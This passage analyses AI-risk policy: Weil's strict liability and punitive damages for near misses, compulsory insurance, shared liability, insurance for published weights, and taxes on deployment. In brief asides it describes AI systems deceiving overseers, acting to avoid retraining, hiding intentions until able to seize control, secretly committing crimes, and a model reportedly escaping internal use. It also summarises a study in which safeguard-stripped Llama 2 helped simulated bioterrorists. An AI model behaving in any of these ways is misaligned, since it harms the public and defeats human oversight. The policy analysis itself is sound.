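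Ten billion dollars is about 54 days of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate. A cost on that scale could delay a release or discourage a company from training the model. But if the chance of catastrophe were one in a million, N would be only $10 million, and a large developer would barely notice. Weil accepts this, and expects developers to continue at roughly the same pace until their expected liability approaches the benefits of their systems.

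Damages that reflected the risk of extinction would be large even if the probability were tiny. American regulators value a life at about $10 million when they assess new rules. At that value, the lives of eight billion people are worth $80 quadrillion, so a one-in-a-million chance of extinction is an expected loss of $80 billion, without counting future generations. States would need to change their wrongful death laws before courts could award such damages. Weil told Filan that almost every state ignores what life was worth to the person who died, so the damages for a quick and painless extinction would logically be zero.

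The catastrophic risk, N, would be very difficult to estimate. Weil proposes that evaluators list the ways a system could cause a catastrophe, then test whether the system is capable of each one and, if so, how likely it is to do it. Adding up the expected harm would give a minimum figure, because the evaluators would miss some possibilities. Experts for each side would then testify, and the jury would choose a number.

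Weil told Filan that juries could be quite inaccurate as long as they didn't systematically err in one direction, because developers respond to the average payment they expect. This holds only if the developer can pay the larger awards. If the correct award is $100 billion, but juries are equally likely to award nothing or $200 billion, a company with only $100 billion would expect to pay $50 billion, half of what it should.

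Developers might also avoid running tests that could reveal a high N. The formula accounts for this in principle, because N depends on what the developer should have known as well as what it knew, but a jury might struggle to work out what the missing tests would have shown. Ramakrishnan expects any form of liability to discourage companies from investigating their models' dangers. He thinks strict liability would make this worse, because evidence that a model caused harm is more costly to a developer that can't escape liability by showing it was careful.

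### Preventing small accidents but not large ones

A developer that pays only after small accidents might concentrate on preventing those. It could, for instance, train a model not to deceive people in clinical trials without making it less likely to deceive people when more is at stake.

The formula partly counters this by raising the award as accidents become rarer. Suppose the developer in the last example halves the chance of the small accident to 5% but leaves the chance of catastrophe unchanged. CT also halves, so the punitive damages double to $200 billion, and the developer still expects to pay $10 billion. Weil concedes that the developer could escape the charge by eliminating compensable accidents altogether. A developer that couldn't pay the larger award could benefit long before eliminating all such accidents. If it had only $100 billion, halving the chance of the accident would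 halve its expected payment, even though the catastrophe was as likely as before.

When a reader of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* worried that liability would deter only small incidents, Weil replied that the formula should give heavy weight to elasticity. For example, a model might cause two kinds of accident with the same expected harm. It might deceive its overseers, with an elasticity of 0.9, or miscalculate drug doses, with an elasticity of 0.1. The average elasticity is 0.5, so the formula multiplies punitive damages by 1.8 for deception and by 0.2 for dosing errors. If N is $10 billion, the developer expects to pay $9 billion of it in deception cases.

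If the estimates were perfect, the developer would expect to pay N in total whatever the elasticities were. The elasticities matter because juries will make mistakes. If deception cases carry most of the punitive damages, a developer trying to avoid those damages will work on preventing deception, which should also reduce the risk of catastrophe. But someone has to estimate the elasticities first, and a precaution that prevents today's accidents may do nothing about a more capable system's behavior.

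### Catastrophes without warning

The proposal also depends on smaller accidents being much more common than catastrophes. If smaller accidents are rare, courts would have to award enormous damages for each one. The table shows the punitive damages needed to charge a developer in full for the risk of a $10 trillion catastrophe.

| Related accidents expected for each catastrophe | Punitive damages per accident |
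|---|---|
| 1,000 | $10 billion |
| 100 | $100 billion |
| 10 | $1 trillion |

Weil told Filan that current insurance policies cover at most around $10 billion. Anthropic's $122 billion in cash and short-term investments would pay for one $100 billion award, but almost no company could afford $1 trillion. A system that behaved well until it could seize control might cause no smaller accidents beforehand.

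Weil says he doesn't know how common warning accidents will be, but he gives several reasons to expect some. A system might care only about finishing its current task and not mind getting caught afterwards. Another might try to take over before it was capable of succeeding, and hurt people in the attempt. A system might also act early because it expected its developer to retrain it and change its goals. He adds that the accidents don't have to happen, as long as developers consider them likely enough to take precautions.

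Some evidence suggests that current models give warnings. Ramakrishnan mentions a model that a frontier company was using internally, which escaped and caused mischief outside. But we can learn little from a model's clumsy failure about how a more capable one would fail. If warnings prove unlikely, Weil would consider requiring approval before release, as the US does for new drugs.

### Misuse and indirect harm

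Strict liability is harder to defend when a user causes the harm. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns to hack into a cryptocurrency wallet and steal the contents. If developers were strictly liable for all misuse, the model's developer would have to pay. He doubts that any court would accept this rule and thinks it would discourage companies from offering useful abilities.

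The doctrine Weil relies on is narrower and covers only foreseeable harm that results from whatever makes the activity abnormally dangerous. Teaching someone to program would probably not qualify, while helping them design a new pathogen might. Ramakrishnan sees many cases in between. A model that can attack a power grid by itself is clearly dangerous, but one that finds flaws in software could help either attackers or defenders. He argues that courts could separate such cases only by weighing risks against benefits, which they already do under negligence.

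A Rhode Island bill that Weil helped to design avoids much of this problem. It would make a developer liable for anything its system did that would be a tort if a human did it, as long as neither the user nor any company that had modified the system intended or could have foreseen it. For example, the developer would have to pay if a user told an agent to start a profitable business and the agent secretly began stealing people's identities. If the user had asked for the thefts, the victims would have to rely on existing law. The bill therefore doesn't cover some of the most serious risks, such as terrorists using a model to build a biological weapon.

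Even under strict liability, victims have to trace their injuries to a particular model. Weil expects this to be easier than tracing climate damage to a particular source of carbon dioxide, but he accepts that some harms are too indirect. In *The limits of liability* (2024), he describes a developer that publishes information about a powerful model and so helps its competitors catch up. The leading companies respond by moving faster and taking less care, and one of their systems later hurts someone. The victim could sue the company that made the system, but not the one that published the information. Liability therefore doesn't charge developers for one of the main ways they speed up everyone's capability growth.

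### Safety research that benefits everyone

Developers may also spend too little on safety research even if they pay for all the harm they cause. Suppose a new alignment technique would cost $300 million to discover and save each of five developers $100 million in expected damages. Together they would save $500 million, but no single company would pay for the research if the others could copy the result.

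Weil regards this as a public good problem that liability cannot solve on its own. He suggests prizes, government subsidies and private philanthropy. He also told Filan that there was a strong case for exempting companies from antitrust law when they shared alignment research, and perhaps when they agreed to slow capability improvements. He added that part of the punitive damages could go to someone other than the victims, and that a legislature could use that money for safety research.

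### Would courts adopt it?

Ryan Calo predicts that American courts won't impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, and his prediction seems sound. The American Law Institute publishes summaries of tort law, called restatements, that many judges follow. The second restatement lists six factors for deciding whether an activity is abnormally dangerous, including how common it is and whether its dangers outweigh its value to the community. The third excludes any activity in common use. Ramakrishnan notes that courts have generally applied strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities to people who use dangerous things, not to those who sell them. He also expects many more developers to build models with dangerous capabilities, which would make it harder to call the activity uncommon.

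Weil doesn't disagree with Calo about what courts are likely to do. He told Filan that courts would need to understand the risks of AI better before they treated any kind of software development as abnormally dangerous. But he thinks that doing so would be a fairly modest extension of existing law, and that courts should make it.

Changing punitive damages would be much harder. Courts normally require proof of malice or recklessness, and the US Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation would rarely be constitutional. The award in the clinical trial example is 200 times the compensation, and the $100 billion award is 2,000 times. There is also no precedent for basing punitive damages on harm that might have happened but did not. In 1998, Shavell and the economist A. Mitchell Polinsky made the less radical proposal that punitive damages should make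 up for cases in which wrongdoers escape liability. If victims recovered in only one case in ten, for example, the total damages in that case would be ten times the harm. Courts have not adopted that idea either.

Weil therefore looks mainly to legislatures. Before the first serious accident, a legislature could set rules for what developers would owe, whereas courts can only decide the cases that reach them. But he acknowledged to Filan that legislatures almost never make it easier to sue, and that some state legislators were afraid to oppose the technology industry. He hopes that if politicians begin to consider banning or pausing advanced AI, making companies pay for the harm they cause will seem moderate by comparison.

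The Future of Life Institute's model bill would enact strict liability but leave out the part of the proposal that deals with near misses. Its thresholds are $1 billion in property damage and 500 people seriously injured. The 100 participants in the clinical trial would therefore still have to prove negligence or a product defect, and the new rule would not make the developer pay anything extra for having risked a catastrophe.

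## The case for compulsory insurance and shared liability

Punitive damages of the kind Weil proposes could reach $100 billion for one accident. A developer that cannot pay such a sum has little reason to fear it. Compulsory insurance would charge the developer in advance, through premiums, for harm it could not afford to cover. Under shared liability, its competitors would have to pay any damages it could not pay itself.

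### Why limited assets weaken deterrence

Shavell analyzed the judgment-proof problem in a 1986 article. Suppose that a company spends x on precautions, which leaves a probability p(x) of an accident that does harm h. Society does best when the company minimizes

x + p(x) × h.

A company whose assets, y, are worth less than the harm an accident would cause, h, can lose only y. It therefore chooses its spending on precautions, x, to minimize x + p(x) × y rather than x + p(x) × h, where p(x) is the probability of an accident. It stops adding precautions when another dollar spent on them would save it less than a dollar in expected losses, even if that dollar would save other people ten.

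In a hypothetical example, a developer has $2 billion in assets and a model with a 5% chance of causing a $20 billion accident. The developer can choose from four precautions.

| Precaution | Cost | Cut in probability | Expected harm prevented | Saving to the uninsured developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better safeguards | $30 million | 2 points | $400 million | $40 million |
| Outside testing | $60 million | 1 point | $200 million | $20 million |
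| Monitoring of users | $100 million | 0.6 points | $120 million | $12 million |
| A second round of tests | $50 million | 0.1 points | $20 million | $2 million |

The first three precautions are worth their cost to society, but the uninsured developer pays only for better safeguards. If it must insure against the full $20 billion and the insurer charges the expected loss, the premium is $1 billion with no precautions and $280 million with the first three. The developer adopts all three, because each one cuts the premium by more than it costs.

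The developer pays the premium whether or not an accident happens, so insurance also affects whether it releases the model. The precautions and premium cost $470 million. Without insurance, the developer would have expected to pay only $90 million for precautions and damages. It would therefore release a model that earns $300 million before these costs if it were uninsured, but not if it had to buy insurance.

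This assumes that the insurer can see which precautions the developer has taken. If it can't, it will charge $1 billion regardless, and the developer won't pay for better safeguards because the insurer covers the whole loss, a problem economists call moral hazard. Compulsory insurance would still prevent some releases, but the models released would be more dangerous than if their developers had no insurance. Insurers usually limit moral hazard by making customers bear part of any loss.

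### The nuclear model

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, after insurers made clear that they would not cover nuclear power at any price utilities could pay, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a study from a Washington think tank. The act spreads the cost of an accident over several layers, and the current sums date from 2024:

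- The operator buys $500 million of private insurance for each site.
- If the damage exceeds that, the owners of all the large reactors in the country share the excess. Each owes up to about $158 million per reactor, plus 5% for legal costs if necessary, and pays in yearly installments. With about 95 reactors, this layer holds more than $15 billion.
- Above a total of about $16 billion, the operators owe nothing more, and Congress decides whether and how to compensate the remaining victims.

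Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes a similar arrangement for AI. A frontier developer would be strictly liable for "Critical AI Occurrences", meaning events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Only the developer would be liable, so victims could not sue the cloud provider or the business that used the model. The developer's liability would be capped, and it would have to carry insurance to cover that liability. Because the definition includes near misses, victims of some smaller accidents could recover damages without proving negligence, which they could not do under the Future of Life Institute's bill.

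Exclusive liability makes more insurance available. If victims could sue everyone in the supply chain, insurers would have to set money aside for the same accident under several companies' policies. When only the developer can be liable, insurers can commit all of that money to the developer's policy.

A company's assets already limit what it can pay after a catastrophe, so compulsory insurance with a liability cap set well above those assets would increase what victims receive. Trout also fears that premiums would be prohibitive without a cap. He doubts that raising the cap far beyond a figure such as $200 billion would make developers more careful, and expects them to do less instead. He regards that as a loss, because AI may bring large benefits that developers can't charge for, but someone who wants to slow capability growth might see the reduced activity as the main attraction of a higher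 cap.

Commercial insurers could cover only a small part of $200 billion. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout estimates that no company has more than $20 billion of cover across all its policies. He has suggested elsewhere that the government could insure developers against larger disasters and charge premiums based on the risk, which would in effect be a Pigouvian tax.

### When insurers make their customers safer

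Trout wrote the later article after joining the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance but did not fund the research. He asks when insurers prevent more harm than moral hazard causes. For this to happen, something must be making companies too careless, and insurers must have both the means and the motive to correct it.

He thinks the approach has the most potential for catastrophes that hurt bystanders. Customers can refuse to buy a product they consider dangerous, and companies learn quickly from small, frequent accidents, but neither pressure does much to prevent a rare disaster that hurts bystanders.

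To his surprise, he concluded that the judgment-proof problem was not the main reason to insure the largest developers. Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta could all pay $20 billion. In 2025 he thought a bill that size might bankrupt the startups, except possibly Anthropic, which now has six times that amount in cash and short-term investments. This weakens the usual argument for compulsory insurance. The richest developers can already pay any sum that commercial insurers could cover, and insurers could not cover a disaster large enough to bankrupt those developers.

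Trout therefore relies more on other causes of carelessness, such as the race for market share and founders' overconfidence. Insurance could also pay for safety research that no developer will fund because competitors would copy the results. An insurer that covered the whole industry would save on claims from every company that used a new technique, so it could afford to fund the research.

Nuclear power offers some encouragement. American Nuclear Insurers, which provides the compulsory insurance, employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and adjusts premiums based on what it finds. Operators also inspect one another through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Trout describes how the institute once led a utility to fire its chief executive and chief operating officer by showing its board and the federal regulator warnings that the managers had ignored.

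A broad insurance mandate would achieve little. If the law required many AI companies to buy about $100 million of cover for all sorts of harm, Trout expects insurers would compete on price, exclude catastrophes where they could and wait to see what claims came in. The largest developers would use captives, which are subsidiaries that insure only their parent company and have no reason to restrain it.

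He would instead require a few frontier developers to carry at least $2 billion of cover for specified catastrophes, and would ban captive insurers. Insurers told him they might offer a few hundred million dollars of cover, for a premium of 6% to 10% of that amount. He expects the market to fail above $500 million. The government would then encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, and threaten to make existing insurers provide joint cover if the developers did not form one.

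Either body would probably be a monopoly, so it could impose strict conditions without losing customers to a more lenient insurer. But under a negligence rule, a monopoly insurer would have a reason to keep the industry's accepted safety standards low, because courts would then find fewer of its customers at fault. Trout therefore prefers strict liability. Another weakness of a mutual is that the companies it was supposed to restrain would own it, and each would want approval for its own models.

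The premium would be a small expense for a leading developer and would not slow its research. Ten percent of $2 billion is $200 million a year, which Anthropic earned about every 26 hours in the third quarter of 2026. The insurer's power to set conditions or refuse cover could slow research, because a developer that had to be insured to operate might need its insurer's consent for a large training run as well as for a release. One of Trout's examples of a catastrophe is a model that escapes during internal testing and commits major cybercrimes, so an insurer covering that risk would have good reason to ask how the company used its models internally.

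### Insuring against the misuse of published weights

A developer that sells access to a model can watch for misuse and repair the safeguards, but it can't do either once people have downloaded the weights. Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023), in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, asked 17 people to pretend to be bioterrorists trying to obtain the 1918 influenza virus. The participants used two versions of Meta's open-weight Llama 2 model. The standard version almost always refused openly malicious requests. The other version, which other developers had modified to remove its safeguards, gave some participants nearly all the key information, although nobody obtained a complete route to the virus in the one to three hours they had. Removing the safeguards had cost about $200, compared with an estimated $5 million to train the original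 model.

Gopal and colleagues argue that under ordinary liability rules, a victim of such an attack could probably blame only the person who removed the safeguards, who might be anonymous. They would make the original developer liable for foreseeable catastrophes above a set threshold, no matter who caused them, and require it to insure against them. Publishing weights without insurance would be a serious crime. The premium would depend on what the model could do, and a model that could not plausibly contribute to a catastrophe would cost nothing to insure. Because insurers charge more when they are uncertain, developers would have a reason to pay for thorough outside tests.

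Developers would bear this cost when they publish a model's weights, not when they train the model or use it internally. They could avoid most of it by selling access instead, which would make misuse easier to control but would not slow their research. The liability would also cover stolen weights, so even a developer that kept its best model private would have a reason to improve its security. But a national law would do little about weights published by a foreign company, since people anywhere could download them.

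### Making competitors pay

The Price-Anderson Act already makes reactor owners pay for accidents at other companies' plants. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes a similar scheme for AI, but without a fixed limit on what each company could owe. If one developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay for all the damage, the other frontier developers would have to cover the rest. A formula would set each company's share according to how risky it was, much as American banks' deposit insurance premiums depend on their risk.

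Suppose that a developer causes $200 billion of harm and can pay only $80 billion. Its three competitors have risk scores of 50, 30 and 20, so they owe $60 billion, $36 billion and $24 billion of the remaining $120 billion. If the disaster had a 1% chance of happening each year, the riskiest competitor's expected liability was $600 million a year. It would have been willing to spend up to $300 million a year on anything that halved the chance, such as giving the other developer a safety technique it had invented.

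Together, the three competitors would gain $600 million a year from halving the risk, but each would prefer the others to pay. Friedman expects them to negotiate agreements on safety practices, outside audits and shared alignment research, or to form a mutual insurer. He thinks such agreements would probably be legal, but suggests an explicit exemption from antitrust law. The lawsuits over the developers' agreement to "pace the frontier" make that exemption look more necessary.

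The main worry is moral hazard, meaning that a developer might take more risks if its competitors would pay for part of the damage. Friedman's simplest answer is to make competitors pay only after the responsible company has run out of money, so that company has as much to lose as before. He also argues that competitors would watch a company more closely if they suspected it was becoming reckless.

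A bigger difficulty is the formula, which Friedman suggests basing on computing power, the size of a company's models and its revenue from AI. These measure how large a developer is, not how careful it is. A company could reduce its share by using less computing power, but not by doubling its spending on safety. The formula would encourage developers to slow down more than to make safer systems, at least until regulators could measure safety well enough to include it.

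Even the incentive to slow down would be modest. If the riskiest competitor in the example halved its score to 25, its share would fall from $60 billion to $40 billion. At a 1% annual chance of disaster, that would save it an average of $200 million a year, about a day of Anthropic's revenue. The other two would owe more, because shares depend on relative scores. Several developers might also be unable to pay their shares if a disaster scared investors away from the whole industry.

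### What insurers offered in late 2026

Insurers have been seeking to exclude AI from their coverage. CSIS reports that a standard clause excluding generative AI from general liability policies became available in January 2026, and that more than 60 American insurers filed for AI exclusions during the year. By April, state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests. W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Others, including AIG, obtained permission to exclude AI but did not immediately use it. In July, the company that writes the standard clauses confirmed that it was drafting one for AI agents.

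In *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI*, Lucas (2026) warned insurance brokers in November that AI exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies, and that most clients had not checked their policies. Erin Kenneally told Hinton (2026), in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*, that insurers were removing AI cover from policies faster than they were adding it. Her company sells insurers evidence for pricing AI risks, so she has a commercial interest in the coverage gap. Exclusions may also be hard to enforce. EconoFact, an economics website, points out that an insurer may be unable to prove that AI played a part in a cyberattack.

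Some specialists do sell cover for AI. Munich Re pays customers when a model performs worse than an agreed standard. Armilla covers losses from errors and invented facts up to $25 million, and AIUC offers up to $50 million per customer. The table compares these limits with the sums a frontier developer might need.

| Amount | What it represents |
|---|---|
| $25 million to $50 million | The most that specialist AI insurers offer one customer |
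| Up to $300 million | OpenAI's reported cover for new AI risks in 2025 |
| $1.5 billion | Anthropic's copyright settlement |
| About $16 billion | Everything available after a nuclear accident under Price-Anderson |
| About $20 billion | Trout's upper limit for one company's commercial cover |
| $125 billion | Damage from Hurricane Katrina, as Friedman gives it |
| $16 trillion | An estimate of what Covid-19 cost the United States, also from Friedman |

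The figure for OpenAI comes from the Financial Times, whose sources disagreed about it, according to Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025). OpenAI and Anthropic were then considering using investors' money to settle lawsuits. CSIS reports that both have also explored captive insurers. Citing Anthropic's prospectus, Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that the company's insurance did not fully cover its copyright settlement. The leading developers therefore bear most of their own risk, which avoids moral hazard but leaves no insurer with a strong reason to inspect them.

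AI developers pass some of the risk to their customers. OpenAI's standard contract limits what it owes a business customer to the fees that customer paid in the previous 12 months, although it covers customers against copyright claims. A business that deploys the model may therefore have to pay for an accident without help from its insurer or OpenAI.

CSIS fears that businesses will avoid AI if they can't insure it. Developers would then lose revenue because of AI exclusions without getting advice on making safer models or rewards for doing so. There was little sign of this by the autumn, as Anthropic's revenue rose by 47% between the second and third quarters of 2026. But many businesses still had older policies that did not mention AI, and CSIS expected exclusions to become more common when those policies came up for renewal.

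### Can insurers price a risk without a loss record?

Insurers normally set premiums using past claims, and no AI catastrophe has happened yet. The record of ordinary accidents is also of limited use because losses vary so widely. CSIS lists losses from false AI-generated content and related failures ranging from 812 Canadian dollars, for bad advice from an airline's chatbot, to Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement. A fault in one widely used model could also produce thousands of claims at once, so insurers could not rely on their usual practice of spreading risk across unrelated customers.

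Cyber insurance shows what can go wrong. In a 2025 study summarized by CSIS, Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff found that insurers competed on price, asked shallow questions about security and paid ransoms that helped to finance further attacks. Insurers may know even less about frontier AI. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded in June 2026 that insurers were left to "price uncertainty rather than risk" because developers restricted access to their strongest models.

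Trout accepts that pricing will be hard, but notes that a government agency would face the same problem. When insurers lack data on past accidents, they can model how one might happen, as they do for nuclear power. He reviewed several such markets and found that insurers coped fairly well with dangers they had identified but could not measure precisely, and badly with dangers they had not considered, such as the attacks of September 11 and the business closures during Covid-19. He therefore proposes that the compulsory insurer search systematically for new threats.

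An insurer can also demand specific precautions without knowing exactly how much each one reduces the risk. Cyber insurers often refuse to cover a company unless its staff need more than a password to log in. An AI insurer could require defenses against prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in a document or web page take control of a model. An insurer that covers the developer could require access to the model, which is harder for one that covers only the developer's customers.

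If an insurer has no better way to price the risk, it can charge according to a company's size and the industries it serves. Trout argues that such crude premiums would still discourage developers from doing too much, even if they did not reward care. The premium would then work like a tax on deployment, but at the prices insurers quoted to him, it would be too small to slow a leading developer.

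The nuclear comparison also has limits. The US has roughly a hundred reactors in known places, under one regulator, and an accident at one is easy to identify. A faulty model could cause losses at thousands of businesses, and it might take years to establish that the model caused them. Making only developers liable would reduce the number of companies to insure, but it would not make the losses easier to trace.

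Compulsory testing could supply some of the missing evidence. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the economists João Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles studied a model in which nobody knows beforehand how much harm an algorithm will do to outsiders. Neither testing nor regulatory approval was enough to produce the best outcome. But when tests were cheap, requiring them and holding developers liable came close to it, even if the developers could not pay for all the harm. For a frontier developer, the largest cost of a test may be the sales it loses while waiting for the result.

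## The case for taxing the release and use of powerful models

A crude insurance premium works much like a tax on deployment, and a government could levy such a tax directly, at a far higher rate. The tax is attractive mainly because developers would pay in advance for harm that courts might never make them pay for.

### Paying before anyone is hurt

A Pigouvian tax, named after the economist Arthur Pigou, charges people for the harm their activity does to others. If each ton of a pollutant does $50 of damage, a factory taxed $50 a ton will emit another ton only when doing so is worth more than the damage. An AI developer could similarly pay for a model's expected harm, either once at release or in small amounts each time someone uses the model.

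Under liability law, a developer pays damages only if a victim can trace an injury to its model and persuade a court. A tax can also cover harms that give nobody grounds to sue, such as job losses, since workers who lose their jobs to a model generally have no claim against its developer. The developer also knows what it will owe, and owes it whether or not anything goes wrong. Like a compulsory insurance premium, the tax therefore also applies to companies that could not pay damages after an accident.

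A tax also depends less than liability does on what the developer believes. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in the latest version of *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, assume that developers are more optimistic about their models than everyone else. In a hypothetical case, a model would earn $200 million, and the government expects it to do $300 million of harm while the developer expects only $100 million. Under liability, the developer releases the model because it expects to come out $100 million ahead. A $300 million tax would stop the release, but if the developer was right, the tax would have blocked a model that would have done more good than harm.

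The three economists find that even this tax fails in their model, because a developer can first release an algorithm to a small group of users and learn from the results. An optimistic developer expects good news, so it values the trial too highly and includes too many people. To correct this, the government would have to know what the developer believes, but the developer would feign pessimism to lower its tax. The economists prefer compulsory trials followed by a regulator's decision. The economist Joshua Gans, whose work they discuss, found that taxes on expected harm could produce the best outcome in a model without hidden disagreement. In practice, the government's estimate of the harm would probably cause more error than oversized trials.

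### A price or a limit?

A government that wants less of an activity can charge for it or cap it. The two would have the same effect if the government knew exactly what the activity was worth to companies. In 1974 the economist Martin Weitzman worked out which is better when the government doesn't know this.

Suppose that each extra unit of the activity is worth less to companies than the one before, by an amount c, and does more harm than the one before, by an amount b. The government knows b and c but misjudges the value of every unit by θ dollars. If it sets a cap using its mistaken estimate, society loses

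θ² ÷ 2(b + c).

A tax based on the same estimate loses (b ÷ c)² times as much as the cap. If the activity proves more valuable than expected, companies can't expand it under the cap but expand it too far under the tax, because the tax per unit stays the same even though each additional unit does more harm than the last.

The tax is therefore better when harm rises less steeply than value falls (b < c). The loss from an error in the tax is a quarter of the loss from an error in the cap if harm rises half as steeply as value falls, and nine times the cap's loss if harm rises three times as steeply.

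A tax is probably better than a cap for dealing with job losses, because each additional company that automates its accounts department does about as much harm as the last. A cap is better for models that could guide a beginner through making a pathogen. Harm rises sharply once any developer releases such a model, so a tax that deterred nine out of ten developers would still fail.

Felipe Calero, blogging as felipecalerof, applies similar reasoning to slowing AI. A government could forbid training runs above 10^27 operations with a cap, but to prevent them with only a tax, it would have to guess what rate no company would pay. However, a cap set too low could devastate the industry, whereas the government can better predict what a tax will cost. A tax also discourages the least valuable uses while letting the most valuable continue. But Calero notes that the companies willing to pay most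 might also pose the greatest risk, for example if they were using AI to speed up AI research.

As AI becomes more valuable, companies are willing to pay more tax, so progress continues. Less of an overhang (improvements in chips and algorithms that companies could exploit suddenly when a restriction ended) therefore builds up under a tax than under a cap. But the tax also slows progress less over time unless the government keeps raising it.

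### What to tax

The simplest design is a flat charge per token. Tokens are the short pieces of text that language models read and write, and developers usually bill for them by the million.

The government could instead take a share of revenue. The *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), which three House Democrats introduced on 6 August, comes close to this. According to *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026), a large AI company would owe the greater of 2% of the value of its tokens or 3% of its revenue from AI services and certain dealings with affiliates. Both rates would rise if unemployment went above 5%.

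A third design charges more for more capable models. The invented example below compares it with the other two. It assumes that every million tokens does 10 cents of harm to outsiders if they come from a weak model and $5 if they come from a strong one, and that developers pass the whole tax on to their customers.

| Tax | Weak model, per million tokens | Strong model, per million tokens | Strong price ÷ weak price |
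|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.00 | $10.00 | 10 |
| Flat, $2 per million tokens | $3.00 | $12.00 | 4 |
| 3% of revenue | $1.03 | $10.31 | 10 |
| Capability-based, equal to the harm | $1.10 | $15.00 | About 14 |

One customer uses the weak model to sort invoices, which is worth $2.50 per million tokens. Another uses the strong model in place of human analysts, which is worth $14, but would get only $3 of value from the weak model. The flat tax stops the invoice sorting and leaves the second customer using the strong model. The 3% tax changes neither customer's choice. The capability-based tax lets the invoice sorting continue and moves the second customer to the weak model. This switch benefits society because the strong model was worth $14 to the customer but cost $15, including the harm to outsiders.

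The designs also differ in how much they encourage developers to build stronger models. In *Notes on Potential Future AI Tax Policy*, written soon after GPT-4 came out, Zvi Mowshowitz considered a tax on each request to a model. He expected developers to respond by training the most powerful model they could, so that each request would be worth the tax. A flat token tax has the same fault, since it makes strong models cheaper relative to weak ones. A capability-based tax reduces the reward for making the next model stronger, at least for a developer that intends to sell it.

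Companies could also trade permits to use computing power. Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, would hand out free permits each year for running models but exempt training. A company's allowance would depend on how much computing it does and on a benchmark for energy efficiency, and an efficient company could sell what it didn't need. Suppose that computing costs a company a dollars per unit, that a permit for one unit trades at b dollars, and that k measures how fast extra computing reduces a model's errors. The company's computing falls from

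(k ÷ a)^(1 ÷ (k + 1)) to (k ÷ (a + b))^(1 ÷ (k + 1)).

If k is 1 and a permit costs three times as much as the computing, the company halves its use.

The proof assumes a fixed allowance, but under the proposed formula a company that computes more this year would receive more permits later, so the total might keep growing. Bornstein and Bedi want to cut emissions and help small companies compete, and their scheme could even speed up capability growth. Exempting training would encourage developers to move computing power into it. Bornstein and Bedi also argue that American limits on chip exports pushed the Chinese company DeepSeek to find cheaper ways of building strong models. Permits that rewarded efficiency might push all developers to do the same. Calero adds that computing is less suited to permit trading than carbon, because a ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes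 from, while a computing operation in a frontier laboratory may be much riskier than one in a startup.

None of these charges falls when a developer takes more care unless the government also measures safety. A deposit would reward care more directly. Bornstein and Bedi suggest refunding it with interest if the model has caused no safety problems after a set period. The incentive would be limited to the size of the deposit, and someone would still have to decide whether the model had caused a safety problem.

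### Why the tax suits jobs better than catastrophes

Calero concludes that a capability-based tax on deployment is the best instrument for slowing job losses, because those losses depend on how widely companies use AI. A flat tax would also discourage uses that help people do their jobs. He assumes, but isn't sure, that more capable models are more likely to replace workers. He would charge a flat rate if job losses depended on the amount of AI use regardless of capability, and would not impose the tax if there were no such losses.

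For catastrophic risk, he recommends limiting research compute instead, because the danger comes mainly from how capable the best models are. A model could also escape from its developer or sabotage its work even if no customer ever paid to use it.

This seems right for a tax on use. A very high tax on releasing models with dangerous abilities might still prevent some misuse, but it would be little different from a ban. It would also give developers a strong reason to keep those models for themselves.

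### How fast to adopt a technology that might prove dangerous

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman (2024) offer a different argument for taxing AI, based on what society can learn by waiting. In their model, every sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If that happens, some sectors that have already switched won't be able to switch back.

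Every year without a disaster makes one seem less likely. In one numerical example, the initial probability of a disaster is 20%, and if one is going to happen, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 uneventful years the probability has fallen to about 8%, and after 40 to about 3%. The best policy is therefore to start with the sectors where the harm would be smallest and add others over time, slowly at first.

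If the new technology lets output grow by 2.6% a year, against 2% for the old one, full adoption should take about 40 years. If it allows 3.8%, adoption should take almost 60. Adoption should be slower in the second case because, in this example, a disaster does harm worth one to five times a sector's output, and the harm grows with the technology's power. A delay also sacrifices less when growth is fast, since most of the benefits lie far in the future. When the possible harm is smaller than the output, a technology that allows faster growth should be adopted faster.

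Companies adopt too quickly because they bear only part of the harm. A tax on use can correct this if each sector has its own rate:

Tax = μ × λ × η × (δ − γ) ÷ (ρ − g) × Q

- μ is the current probability that there will be a disaster.
- λ is the rate at which it arrives each year if there is going to be one.
- η is the chance that the sector can't switch back.
- δ is the harm to society and γ the part the company bears, both as multiples of Q.
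- ρ is the discount rate and g the technology's growth rate.
- Q is how productive the technology is now.

If the harm in a sector would be three times output and the company would bear half of it, the tax starts at about 54% of what the sector produces with the new technology and falls to about 23% after 20 years without a disaster. The other values are the same as in the slower-growth example (η is 0.5 and ρ is 4%). The tax eventually falls to zero only if λ is greater than g, meaning that reassurance accumulates faster than the potential harm grows.

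These numbers are very sensitive to the assumptions. With growth at 3.8%, the initial tax in the same sector would be 375% of output, which amounts to a ban. The two economists warn that the true values are hugely uncertain. They also assume that society learns at the same speed however widely it uses the technology. Gans found that if people learn about the harms by using AI, and can stop using it, faster adoption may be better.

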